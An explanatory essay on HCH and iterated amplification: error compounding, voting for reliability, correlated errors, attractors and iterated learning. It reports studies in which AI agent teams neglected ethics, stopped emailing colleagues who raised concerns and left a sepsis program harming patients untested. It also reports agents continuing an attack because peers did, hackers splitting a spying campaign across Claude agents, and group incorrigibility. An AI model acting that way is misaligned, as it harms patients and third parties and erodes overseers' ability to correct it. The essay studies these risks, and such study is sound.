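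Later in 2018, Armstrong and Christiano discussed what each step has to preserve. Being nice isn't enough, since a model may be nice only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain options. Christiano confirmed that an aligned model must also judge more powerful models in a way that preserves alignment, including the ability to judge the next ones. That property does carry over from step to step, but it is now much harder to know that Hugh has it at the start, because he would have to judge his first helpers well enough to secure every later generation.

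Armstrong thought any candidate property would probably fail to carry over from one step to the next, already contain a full account of human values, or be too narrow to make the final system good. He thought it less likely that the induction would work but need only a step or two. One commenter disagreed, and described an AI that knows it doesn't understand what people want and keeps asking them. Such a system might go through many useful steps before it settled on an account of their values. Christiano had something similar in mind, but nobody in the exchange had a proof.

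The difficulty also affects proposals that don't use trees. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) but keeps the idea of an agent that does only what its supervisor would approve of now. A plan to brainwash the supervisor then scores badly, because the supervisor judges it before being brainwashed. But a supervisor can't judge a plan that depends on physics they have never heard of. Yudkowsky's one-day workers face the same problem, and Byrnes doesn't claim to solve it.

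### Teams of identical agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same language model, using twelve tasks that set business goals against ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored ethics because their instructions didn't include it. When other agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues stopped emailing them. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics almost vanished on two of the three kinds of task and stayed the same on the third.

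Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the most capable model tested, programs written by teams of agents caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. The same model's gap on a news recommendation task was only 3 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it was harming patients, and try to fix it. Across all the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and give all the agents a shared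 document of safety requirements.

These experiments resemble HCH in one important way, because every member of a team is a copy of the same model. But they don't show that a group of fully aligned agents went wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes this point about several studies of AI groups, none of which establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The groups may have exposed flaws that their members already had.

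In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) concludes from several recent cases that safe agents often don't make a safe group. In one case, hackers split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had separate Claude agents carry them out. In another, agents reasoned that they should continue an attack because their peers were doing it, but Anderson thinks they had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

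Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that are individually corrigible can also become incorrigible as a group when they respond strategically to one another. The result depends on particular conditions, so some ways of combining agents may still preserve corrigibility.

A single agent could understand the whole program in the sepsis experiment, so the failures were more ordinary than the one Yudkowsky feared, and putting one agent in charge of safety helped. Hugh could similarly ask one copy to check the entire plan for his mother. But if his copies are inventing something that nobody can learn in a day, none of them could check the whole plan.

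## How fast do errors build up, and can they be corrected?

Suppose Hugh's question takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step spoils the final answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of a spoiled answer is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a chain of ten steps fails about 10 per cent of the time, a chain of a hundred about 63 per cent, and a chain of a thousand about 99.996 per cent. Errors also build up in amplification. If each answer draws on ten weaker helpers, the failure rate grows roughly tenfold per round, so a model that initially fails on one question in a billion fails on more than half after nine rounds.

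The formula is too pessimistic if later copies can repair mistakes. If they notice and fix an existing error with probability r at each step, the chance that the work contains an error settles at ε/(ε + r) in a long chain. With an error rate ε of 1 per cent per step and r at 10 per cent, that is about 9 per cent. A long deliberation can therefore stay mostly sound, provided that the copies can still recognise errors. Value drift threatens that ability. Copies who have come to see keeping promises as mere sentimentality won't repair a plan that breaks one, so r is close to zero for that error.

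### Three copies and a vote

John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a reliable machine can be made from unreliable parts. His method runs three copies of each part of a computation and passes on the majority result. In 2016 Christiano proposed a similar method for deliberation, called reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable reasoners so that the group fails less often than each member.

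Christiano treats each reasoner as aligned with probability 1 − ε and as an active adversary with probability ε. Three of them talk for a while and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two or three reasoners are bad, the group fails. The probability of this is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³,

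or about 3ε² when ε is small.

Much more often, exactly one reasoner is bad (probability about 3ε). If the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and the failure rate would be back at about ε. So the scheme helps only if the two good reasoners can recognise good proposals better than chance. The failure rate of 3ε² is the best case, in which they always reject the bad proposal.

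The gain can be very large, but it depends heavily on whether the reasoners fail independently. The table shows a chain of 1,000 steps in which a single copy fails 1 per cent of the time. In the last two rows, half of the errors affect every copy at once.

| Who does each step | Failure rate per step | Chance that all 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 0.004% |
| Three copies, independent errors | 0.03% | 74% |
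| Three copies, half the errors shared | 0.51% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited copies, half the errors shared | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Voting removes nearly all independent errors but no shared ones, so even a small fraction of shared errors matters in a large tree. In the tree of 1.1 billion person-days, independent three-way voting would cut the expected number of bad days from about 1,100 to about 0.003. But if one bad day in a thousand came from a weakness that all copies of Hugh have, about one bad day would remain after the vote.

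Before the votes can be counted, a reader has to decide whether two paragraphs recommend the same thing, and that reader may be another copy of Hugh. If the reader also fails 1 per cent of the time, each voted step fails about 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. Von Neumann faced the same difficulty, because the parts that took the majority were unreliable too. In his scheme, redundancy keeps the error at each layer near 1 per cent instead of letting it grow from layer to layer. With three-way voting, this works only if the part that takes the majority fails less than one time in six.

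### Agreement, ability and time

Three circuits always produce a clear majority because each has only two possible outputs, as Lyons noted in a 1962 account of triple redundancy in computers. But three copies of Hugh might each suggest a different plan, such as converting the downstairs room, renting a flat nearby or hiring a live-in carer. All three plans could be good, but none would have a majority.

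Christiano illustrates the problem with 99 good answers and one bad one. A reasoner picks one of the hundred at random, so it fails 1 per cent of the time. If reasoners who pick different good answers can't agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no amount of voting brings the failure rate below 1 per cent. Good reasoners must therefore be able to settle on the same good answer.

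This is harder when the task takes several steps. Suppose the group chooses the plan to convert the room, and only the copy who proposed it knows how the later stages fit together. If that copy fails on the third day, the other two can't take over. Christiano's scheme needs the group to develop a shared understanding of the plan, so that any member could continue it.

The reasoners also need similar abilities. A bad reasoner who is much cleverer than the other two may not get its own proposal accepted, but it can tip the choice towards whichever of their proposals contains a flaw that they can't see. All of them also need time to argue. The more time Hugh's copies spend criticising one another's plans, the less they have for making plans, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable.

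Whether this trade is worth making depends on the rates. Suppose a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs an amount of capability Δ. A round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and gains Δ′. One round of voting then pays for log R / log R′ rounds of capability amplification, so the system gains overall if

Δ′/log(R′) > Δ/log(R).

With ε at 1 per cent and independent errors, voting makes R about 33. If each round of delegation makes failure ten times likelier, one round of voting offsets about one and a half rounds of delegation. The system then gains capability overall if a round of delegation adds at least two thirds of the capability that a round of voting removes. If half the errors are shared, the first vote makes R only about 2. Nearly all the remaining errors are shared, so a second vote makes R barely more than 1, and log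 R is close to zero. At that point, no realistic gain in capability from delegation can offset the loss from voting.

Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but far from certain. He wrote that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak aligned ones.

### How many votes are a thousand copies worth?

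If the simulation is deterministic, three copies of Hugh that start in the same state and receive the same question write identical answers, so voting achieves nothing. Changing the question's wording or simulating Hugh on different days would make the answers somewhat independent, but evidence from people who answer a question more than once suggests that the effect would be small.

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors guessed the number of objects in a large transparent container, many of them repeatedly. Averaging a person's guesses improved accuracy, but averaging five or ten guesses from one person helped less than averaging one guess from each of two people. With the effect of learning over time removed, even endless guesses from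 one person would be only about as accurate as single guesses averaged across 1.5 people. This is because stable biases varied between people about twice as much as random noise varied each person's guesses, and averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise.

The same calculation applies to votes. If any two voters' errors have correlation ρ, then n voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

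independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied repeated attempts at competition mathematics. As n grows, the total never exceeds 1/ρ. A bias with twice the variance of the noise gives a correlation of two thirds and a limit of 1.5, which matches the casino data.

Waiting between guesses helped somewhat. Two guesses from the same person had a correlation of more than 0.8 when submitted at once, but about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. Expertise can have the opposite effect. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Twelve practice trials with feedback made people much more accurate, but their answers then varied so little that averaging several from one person no longer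 helped. A careful and consistent Hugh is therefore useful at every step, but his copies are poor at checking one another's work.

In the worst case, voting amplifies an error. If each copy who works on costs has a 20 per cent chance of forgetting that Hugh's wife is exhausted, a majority of three copies forgets it about 10 per cent of the time. But if each has a 60 per cent chance, a majority of three forgets it about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters who share an influence grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. An input that reliably misleads Hugh has this effect, so reliability amplification does not protect against it.

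Language models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes how this happens within one model. If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples raises the chance that at least one of them is right, but also the chance that the vote is wrong.

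Thinking longer can make agreement less informative too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to coincide when reasoning was on. If people behave similarly, giving each copy of Hugh a week instead of a day would reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by voting.

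One remedy is to use copies of several people. In the casino data, with the effect of learning removed, averaging the guesses of two people worked better than averaging any number of guesses from one. But different people can share a bias. In 2015 the typical guess (the geometric mean) was 86 per cent too high. On questions of value, other people also bring different values as well as different errors. A vote between Hugh, his sister and a neighbour may catch more of Hugh's mistakes, but the result is no longer simply what Hugh would conclude.

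### A million steps without an error

Voting works extremely well when errors are mostly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 discs takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models working alone had failed beyond five or six discs.

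Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and returned one move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. It also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

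If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose p is 99 per cent. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of finishing a million steps without an error is about 34 per cent. With a lead of four, it is about 99 per cent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step.

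Voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got none of them wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting to settle, for no apparent reason.

On a different puzzle, steps like that one made the models fail. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces on a single row swap sides by sliding and jumping. The models again had the strategy and made one move per call. Most moves were easy, but on a few "hard steps" a model was wrong more than half the time, and in the same way, so extra votes didn't help. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the version with 15 pieces a side, which takes 255 moves, yet it solved the 288-move version 96 per cent of the time. The longer puzzle was easier because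 it contained no step that the model consistently got wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé got past the hard steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the 255-move puzzle every time. A copy of Hugh who sees only one small question has a similar weakness, because he can't notice when an earlier answer made no sense, though he also can't be confused by reasoning he never reads. Letting him look at neighbouring questions would help him catch such errors, but would also expose him to more of what the other copies believe. Different models found different steps hard, which is some evidence for mixing reasoners, at least where everybody agrees on what counts as a correct move.

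### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The compounding formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, provides some data on this. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes, and estimates the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted METR's early results well. Under this model, each agent's success rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

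Under this model, an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time only on tasks about one seventieth as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than a minute. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model predicts about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the results might mix people of different ability.

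In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A more flexible curve fitted the data better. It puts the probability of success on a task of length t at exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If the same held for long deliberations, a process that survived its early stages would become steadily safer.

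But the same curve can appear when no failure rate falls. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks, and a 10 per cent chance on the other half. It succeeds on about 63 per cent of ten-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6 per cent success on hour-long tasks, but the agent succeeds on 27 per cent, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that stays constant or even rises within each task.

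Zhao looked instead at how often an agent succeeds twice on the same task. None of the main analyses showed a falling failure rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising one. That finding depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, and it disappears in METR's newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that people were actually timed on. Difficulty may also increase faster with task length for AI agents than for people.

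Repeated runs of the same agent also share some of their errors. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Voting between runs could help only on the tasks with mixed results.

More controlled experiments suggest one way that errors cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns, and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering were not affected, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a similar decline in nine older or smaller models,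 whose accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long task to 44 per cent in the last third. Once they had made an error, they rarely recovered. The weaker version of HCH gives some protection against this, since each copy starts without a long record of mistakes, but in a relay each worker's notes would carry the mistakes forward.

### Questions without an answer key

All of these tasks have right answers that a computer can check. Meyerson and colleagues knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure the model's error rate and use it to choose the size of the winning margin. To measure how often Hugh's copies misjudge the weight of a promise, someone would already have to know the right weight. The other safeguards don't transfer well either. Rambling or badly formatted answers were signs that a model was confused, but a copy who has stopped caring about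 promises can still write a short, tidy answer.

The puzzle solvers also received their strategy in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a given strategy from insight, which includes working out how to approach a problem. Their early tests of letting agents vote on how to split up a task were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers. When Hugh's copies split a question, they also make value judgments, and a mistake at that stage can persist even if every later step is correct.

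Discussion can also spread errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step system as a form of error correction, but leaves debate outside its main theory because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Christiano's reasoners have to debate because they need to settle on one of many good answers. A copy who argues well for a bad plan may therefore change the other two votes, so that errors that began as independent become shared.

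Voting should still help with factual questions. Three copies are less likely than one to misread the care home's fees, and a tree that gets its facts right has fewer chances to go wrong about values by accident. On value questions, a unanimous vote is as hard to interpret as agreement between reruns of the tree, because a tendency that all the copies share may be one of Hugh's values or one of his weaknesses.

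## What is an attractor, and could a tree of humans fall into one?

An attractor is a small set of messages or states that a repeated process tends to enter and then stay in. A tree of Hugh's copies could fall into one because the copies read one another's work, so a weakness they all share can build up from copy to copy instead of only tilting each answer separately. For example, if a gloomy question makes a copy write gloomy sub-questions, a whole branch of the tree can become gloomy even though no single copy has made a mistake that a vote would catch.

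Attractors are easy to confuse with fixed points. A fixed point is a way of answering questions that stays the same when the person using it consults copies of themselves that already answer that way. Fixed points matter for whether HCH has a definite meaning.

### Can HCH have more than one solution?

Imagine a giant table with every message Hugh might receive, up to some maximum length, and a reply beside each one. Hugh sits in a room with one of these messages, looks up as many entries in the table as he likes, and writes his own reply. Repeating this for every message produces a new table. If T is the table he consults and F(T) is the table he produces, then HCH is a table for which

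F(T) = T.

There may be several such tables. Suppose that Hugh, asked whether to keep his promise, looks up the same question in the table and repeats whatever he finds. The table then reproduces itself whether that entry is "yes" or "no". If he always writes the opposite of what he finds, no table reproduces itself, and each application of F flips the entry between "yes" and "no".

cousin_it's brainwashing "universal answer" is a fixed point too, since Hugh will reproduce any table that has it in every entry. cousin_it also had a less exotic example, a version of HCH that is irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. A copy who asks for the proof learns only that he can't have it, and repeats this in his own answer. As Christiano conceded, somebody has to rule out bad solutions like these.

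A Harry Potter fan novel by Yudkowsky shows how an unwanted fixed point can turn up in a plan that seems to exclude it. Harry can travel a few hours back in time, and he wants the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read a note from his future self, multiply the two numbers on it, and take the same note back if the product is right. Otherwise he will take back the next pair to try. Under this plan, only the correct factors, 397 and 457, make a consistent loop. But when he unfolds the note, he finds a warning, in shaky handwriting, not to mess with time. It frightens him so much that he copies it out and takes the copy back. The warning is also a fixed point, because Harry abandons his plan when he reads it. Hugh might similarly write down a sensible policy for answering questions and then abandon it when a strange enough message arrives.

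Trees of limited depth mostly avoid the problem. The copies on the bottom level consult nobody, so their table, T₀, depends only on Hugh. The level above consults T₀ and produces F(T₀), the next level produces F(F(T₀)), and so on to the top. Each table follows from the one below it, so the tree has exactly one answer to each question. A universal answer can't exist in such a tree only because copies repeat it, since some copy has to write it first.

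This requires the chain of questions to end. Ought describes a safeguard in which each copy has a budget and decides how much of it to give a helper. A budget ends circular questioning, but the circle can still do harm. One copy may ask whether a promise outweighs happiness, his helper may ask whether a good person would keep this promise, and the next helper may get the original question back with no budget left. He guesses, and by the time his guess reaches the first copy, it looks like the result of careful work. Vaniver suggested passing down a record of the questions so far, which would let the last helper notice that the question had repeated.

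Training can bring the problem back. If a model learns to predict what people write after consulting it, it can improve its score by giving answers that people respond to predictably. Alignment writer Charlie Steiner, who has analysed HCH in terms of attractors, suggests that preventing such self-fulfilling predictions may require expensive training data with a large share of work by actual people. A commenter proposed that the model should ask a real person whenever several explanations fit its past data but lead to different predictions of what that person would write.

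### Questions travel down and answers travel up

A finite tree has only one solution, but that solution can still contain attractors. Steiner looks for them separately in the questions passed down the tree and the answers passed back up.

Before Hugh has received any replies, his first sub-question depends only on the question he was given. The copy who receives that sub-question writes a first sub-question that depends only on it, and so on down the tree. For the tree to be finite, this chain must reach one particular attractor, which is to ask nothing further. Other attractors can keep the chain from ending. If Hugh always responds to a question about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and to a question about the drugs by asking about vaccines, only a budget will stop him. A pattern can also persist down the chain without preventing it from ending. Steiner's example is very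 sad text, which might make its reader write more very sad text.

Downward patterns can spread widely, because a copy who has picked one up may put it into every question he writes. In the tree with ten levels and ten queries per person, suppose Hugh begins by asking how to avoid being "sentimental" about his will. If each question written by Hugh, or by a copy who has read this framing, has a 90 per cent chance of carrying it, about 39 per cent of the copies on the bottom level will receive it, or nearly 390 million.

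Hugh acts on the answer at the top, though, and answers are harder to analyse because each one depends on a question and several replies. Almost certainly, no small set of replies would make Hugh answer with another reply from the same set whatever the question. Steiner therefore uses "probable attractor" to mean a set of messages that usually leads to another message in the same set, given everything else that might influence the reader.

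A probable attractor has a limited lifetime, because the chance of losing it builds up over hand-offs, as errors do. A pattern that starts at the bottom of a ten-level tree has to survive nine hand-offs to reach Hugh. If its chance of surviving each one is 50 per cent, it reaches him 0.2 per cent of the time. This rises to 39 per cent if the chance is 90 per cent, and to 91 per cent if it is 99 per cent. But the chance of surviving a hand-off may rise as the pattern becomes familiar. If the chance of losing it is 1 per cent at the first hand-off and halves each time after that, those chances add up to 2 per cent, so the pattern has at least a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever.

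Steiner is unsure how common probable attractors are. They seem common if the disturbances at each step are small and random, and rare if the disturbances are the worst possible. The idea also predicts little if the tree is too shallow to reach its attractors or has a vast number of tiny ones.

### Patterns that repair themselves

Each copy answers in his own words, so a lasting pattern has to survive rewording. If somebody discovered an exact sequence of flashing lights that made viewers reproduce it, one small copying error would probably stop it from working, so Steiner thinks it would make a terrible attractor. With a good attractor, when a message strays a little from the pattern, the reader's ordinary reactions bring the next message closer to it again. For example, if a summary only hints that Hugh's promise is childish, a copy who hates to seem childish may say so outright. The strongest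 attractors would therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature.

Many candidate attractors are mundane. A copy who receives a problem framed one way may pass that framing on to his helpers, even though he would have been happy to think about it differently. A mood might spread, as might a convincing argument for dropping the assigned question and working on something more important. Steiner thinks the only messages that are probably bad in themselves are those that people pass on against their own sensible resolutions, such as an irresistible joke or a seductive conspiracy theory. Competition between such messages could make the surviving ones even more persuasive.

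Even the harmless-looking patterns could make the answers worse, since they last because of human psychology, which may have little to do with whether they are right. Careful answers might also encourage more careful answers, so some attractors could be good. But Steiner sees no reason to expect a single "good reasoning" attractor that the tree would reach from every question. If Hugh is in an unproductive frame of mind, it will affect both the questions he writes and how he interprets the replies. He could ask his copies for anything that might change his mind, but he would then get whatever people like him find hardest to resist passing on.

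Steiner presents all this as speculation, and it rests on no experiments. It suggests that attractors need a different remedy from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they rarely turn up unless somebody is searching for them. Changing how the tree works may be enough to remove attractors, even though they turn up without any adversary.

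### Where a chain of learners ends up

Research on how languages change offers a more exact theory. Children learn their language from adults who learned it the same way. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this kind of transmission iterated learning.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows the rules of probability. Each learner has a prior, P(h), which is the probability they give to a hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, they have a posterior,

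P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d).

The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these posterior probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. All the learners share the same prior, P(h). Griffiths and Kalish proved that, whatever the first learner saw, the probability that a learner holds h approaches P(h) as the chain gets longer.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose the hypotheses at some point in the chain already follow the prior. The data then have overall probability P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

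Σ_d P(h|d) P(d) = P(h) Σ_d P(d|h) = P(h),

since the probabilities of all the possible data under h add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and standard results show that the chain approaches it from any starting point. Intuitively, the first learner's data enter the chain once, but the prior acts at every step.

In a relay of Hugh's copies, the data are the notes and the prior is whatever Hugh is inclined to believe before he reads them. The chain therefore keeps returning to Hugh's own inclinations, which is partly good. But the prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, such as limits on working memory, so it may not match what Hugh would endorse. And if the third copy finds an excellent reason to change his mind but conveys it imperfectly in his notes, that reason will have almost no influence by the thousandth shift.

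The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior, that each learns from a single predecessor, and that they know how likely each hypothesis is to produce given data. The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other. Griffiths and Kalish call a hypothesis a sink if the chain can enter it but never leave. A chain with several sinks ends up in one of them, and which one depends partly on where the chain started. The theorem's assumptions fit a relay better than a tree, because a copy in a tree reads several answers at once.

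The assumption that learners sample is also doubtful for Hugh. People who have to report a conclusion usually give the one they think most likely, and Griffiths and Kalish show that this exaggerates the prior. In their simplest case, two hypotheses agree about some observations and disagree about the rest. Suppose they agree about half, learners produce a mistaken observation 5 per cent of the time, and each learner sees one observation. With a prior of 60 to 40, a chain of samplers holds the favoured hypothesis 60 per cent of the time in the long run. Learners who always choose the likelier hypothesis hold it about 95 per cent of the time, because they settle every ambiguous case in its favour. They would still hold it about 95 per cent of the time if the prior were 51 to 49.

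According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, weak biases in individual learners may be enough to produce features that nearly all languages share. The same process could produce the exaggerated human nature that Steiner expects. If Hugh finds promises slightly embarrassing, and his copies must choose one reading of each ambiguous note, the last copy may give promises no weight.

Longer notes only slow the approach to the prior for samplers, but for learners who choose the likeliest hypothesis they also reduce the exaggeration. Kirby describes simulations in which, up to a limit, regular languages emerged faster when each learner saw less data. Learners can reconstruct a rule from a few examples, but they can learn an irregular form only if they meet it. Hugh's copies all remember his promise, so they can't lose it this way, but they could lose a compromise that one of them works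 out, such as keeping the promise unless one of the children falls ill. That compromise is like an irregular form, and one careless summary can erase it, while a later copy could reconstruct "maximise total happiness" from almost any worked example. Short notes may therefore favour simple theories over careful exceptions, even if nobody argues against the exceptions.

### A two-view example

Let A be the view that Hugh's promise counts for something in itself, and B the view that only total happiness matters. At each step, a copy who receives notes supporting A has a 2 per cent chance of moving to B, and a copy who receives notes supporting B has a 0.5 per cent chance of moving to A. If aₙ is the probability that the chain holds A after n steps, then

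aₙ₊₁ = 0.98aₙ + 0.005(1 − aₙ) = 0.975aₙ + 0.005.

In the long run this settles at 0.005/(0.005 + 0.02) = 0.2. A chain that starts at A therefore holds A after n steps with probability

aₙ = 0.2 + 0.8(0.975)ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance of holding A, starting from A | Chance of holding A, starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 82% | 4% |
| 39 | 50% | 13% |
| 100 | 26% | 18% |
| 200 | 21% | 20% |
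| Limit | 20% | 20% |

After 100 steps, whether Hugh began by believing in promises changes the chance that a run is in A by only 8 percentage points. A single run keeps switching between the two states, spending about 50 steps at a time in A and about 200 in B, so the answer Hugh gets depends on when the relay stops.

The limit comes from the same formula as the error rate of a chain in which copies repair mistakes, with moves to B as the errors and moves back to A as the repairs. If more careful copies made both rates ten times lower, the chain would approach the same limit more slowly. It would hold A with probability 82 per cent after 100 steps and 27 per cent after 1,000, and the probability would still end at 20 per cent. If copies never moved back from B, B would be a sink, and the probability of holding A would be 13 per cent after 100 steps and would shrink towards zero.

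The rates could have many causes. If the copies are Bayesian samplers, the 20 per cent is how strongly they favour A before reading any notes. The asymmetry might also arise because B is easier to state in one sentence. Hugh would have to know the cause to tell whether the chain had learned something or drifted.

Returning to what Hugh originally said can keep the chain near A. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of putting the notes aside, rereading Hugh's first statement and passing on A. The chain then holds A about 85 per cent of the time in the long run. If the chance is only 1 per cent, it holds A about 43 per cent of the time. In the Bayesian version, every copy could read the original statement together with the latest notes, and the chain would settle at what the statement supports instead of at the bare prior. Evidence from outside the chain can have the same effect. *When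 extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which learners also had to talk about events in the world, and the chain ended closer to what those events supported.

Going back to the original statement hinders good changes as much as bad ones. If B were a view that Hugh would gladly accept once he understood it, the same policy would still keep the chain at A 85 per cent of the time. Copies could reduce this problem by passing on their reasons and their level of confidence along with their conclusions. The next copy could then check the argument against Hugh's statement instead of having to choose between an old conclusion and a new one.

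### Would different people and longer turns help?

Ordinary thinking is also a repeated process, since people resume each morning where they stopped the night before. A commenter on Steiner's account argued that if people could solve a problem by their own research, a good enough imitation of them could too, so if the imitation would end in a bad attractor, the research would as well.

Steiner agreed that ordinary life probably has attractors, but thought HCH would have larger, longer-lasting and stranger ones. One reason is that HCH uses the same personality everywhere. In an office, a joke that one person can't resist may bore a colleague, who doesn't pass it on. Suppose Hugh passes on a certain message 99 per cent of the time and other people pass it on half the time. The message has a 91 per cent chance of surviving nine hand-offs between copies of Hugh, but only about a 6 per cent chance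 if four of the nine readers are other people.

The other reason is that copies exchange short messages, while a person who sleeps on a problem wakes up with nearly all of yesterday's thoughts. A copy who reads that promises are "sentimental" doesn't know what doubts the writer felt but left out. Steiner added that the copies may also feel obliged to produce an answer, whereas a person can stop for the day with the problem half solved.

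The commenter replied that HCH could simulate several people, perhaps as members of a shared forum, and give them longer turns. Someone with two weeks could spend the first week catching up on earlier work and the second extending it. The participants could also pass on their most useful thoughts without pretending to have an answer. Steiner accepted that these problems have fairly obvious solutions if the people are simulated accurately, but expected more trouble with trained approximations.

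Longer turns reduce the number of hand-offs. In the two-view example, the probability of A after 100 days of work is 26 per cent with one-day turns. With ten-day turns it would be 82 per cent, provided that the changes happen when one copy reads another's notes. If people's views change just as much while they are thinking alone, longer turns don't help.

Using several people also helps with double counting. Navarro and colleagues simulated a jury whose members vote in turn on a notepad, and each can make out the previous vote. The jurors have all heard the same evidence and are each 60 per cent confident that the plaintiff should win, but they wrongly treat the previous vote as fresh evidence that is right 90 per cent of the time. By the twelfth juror, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff has risen to about 67 per cent, and the jurors nearly always vote as a bloc. Copies of Hugh who share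 all his memories could easily make this mistake, whereas his sister's agreement would be at least partly fresh evidence.

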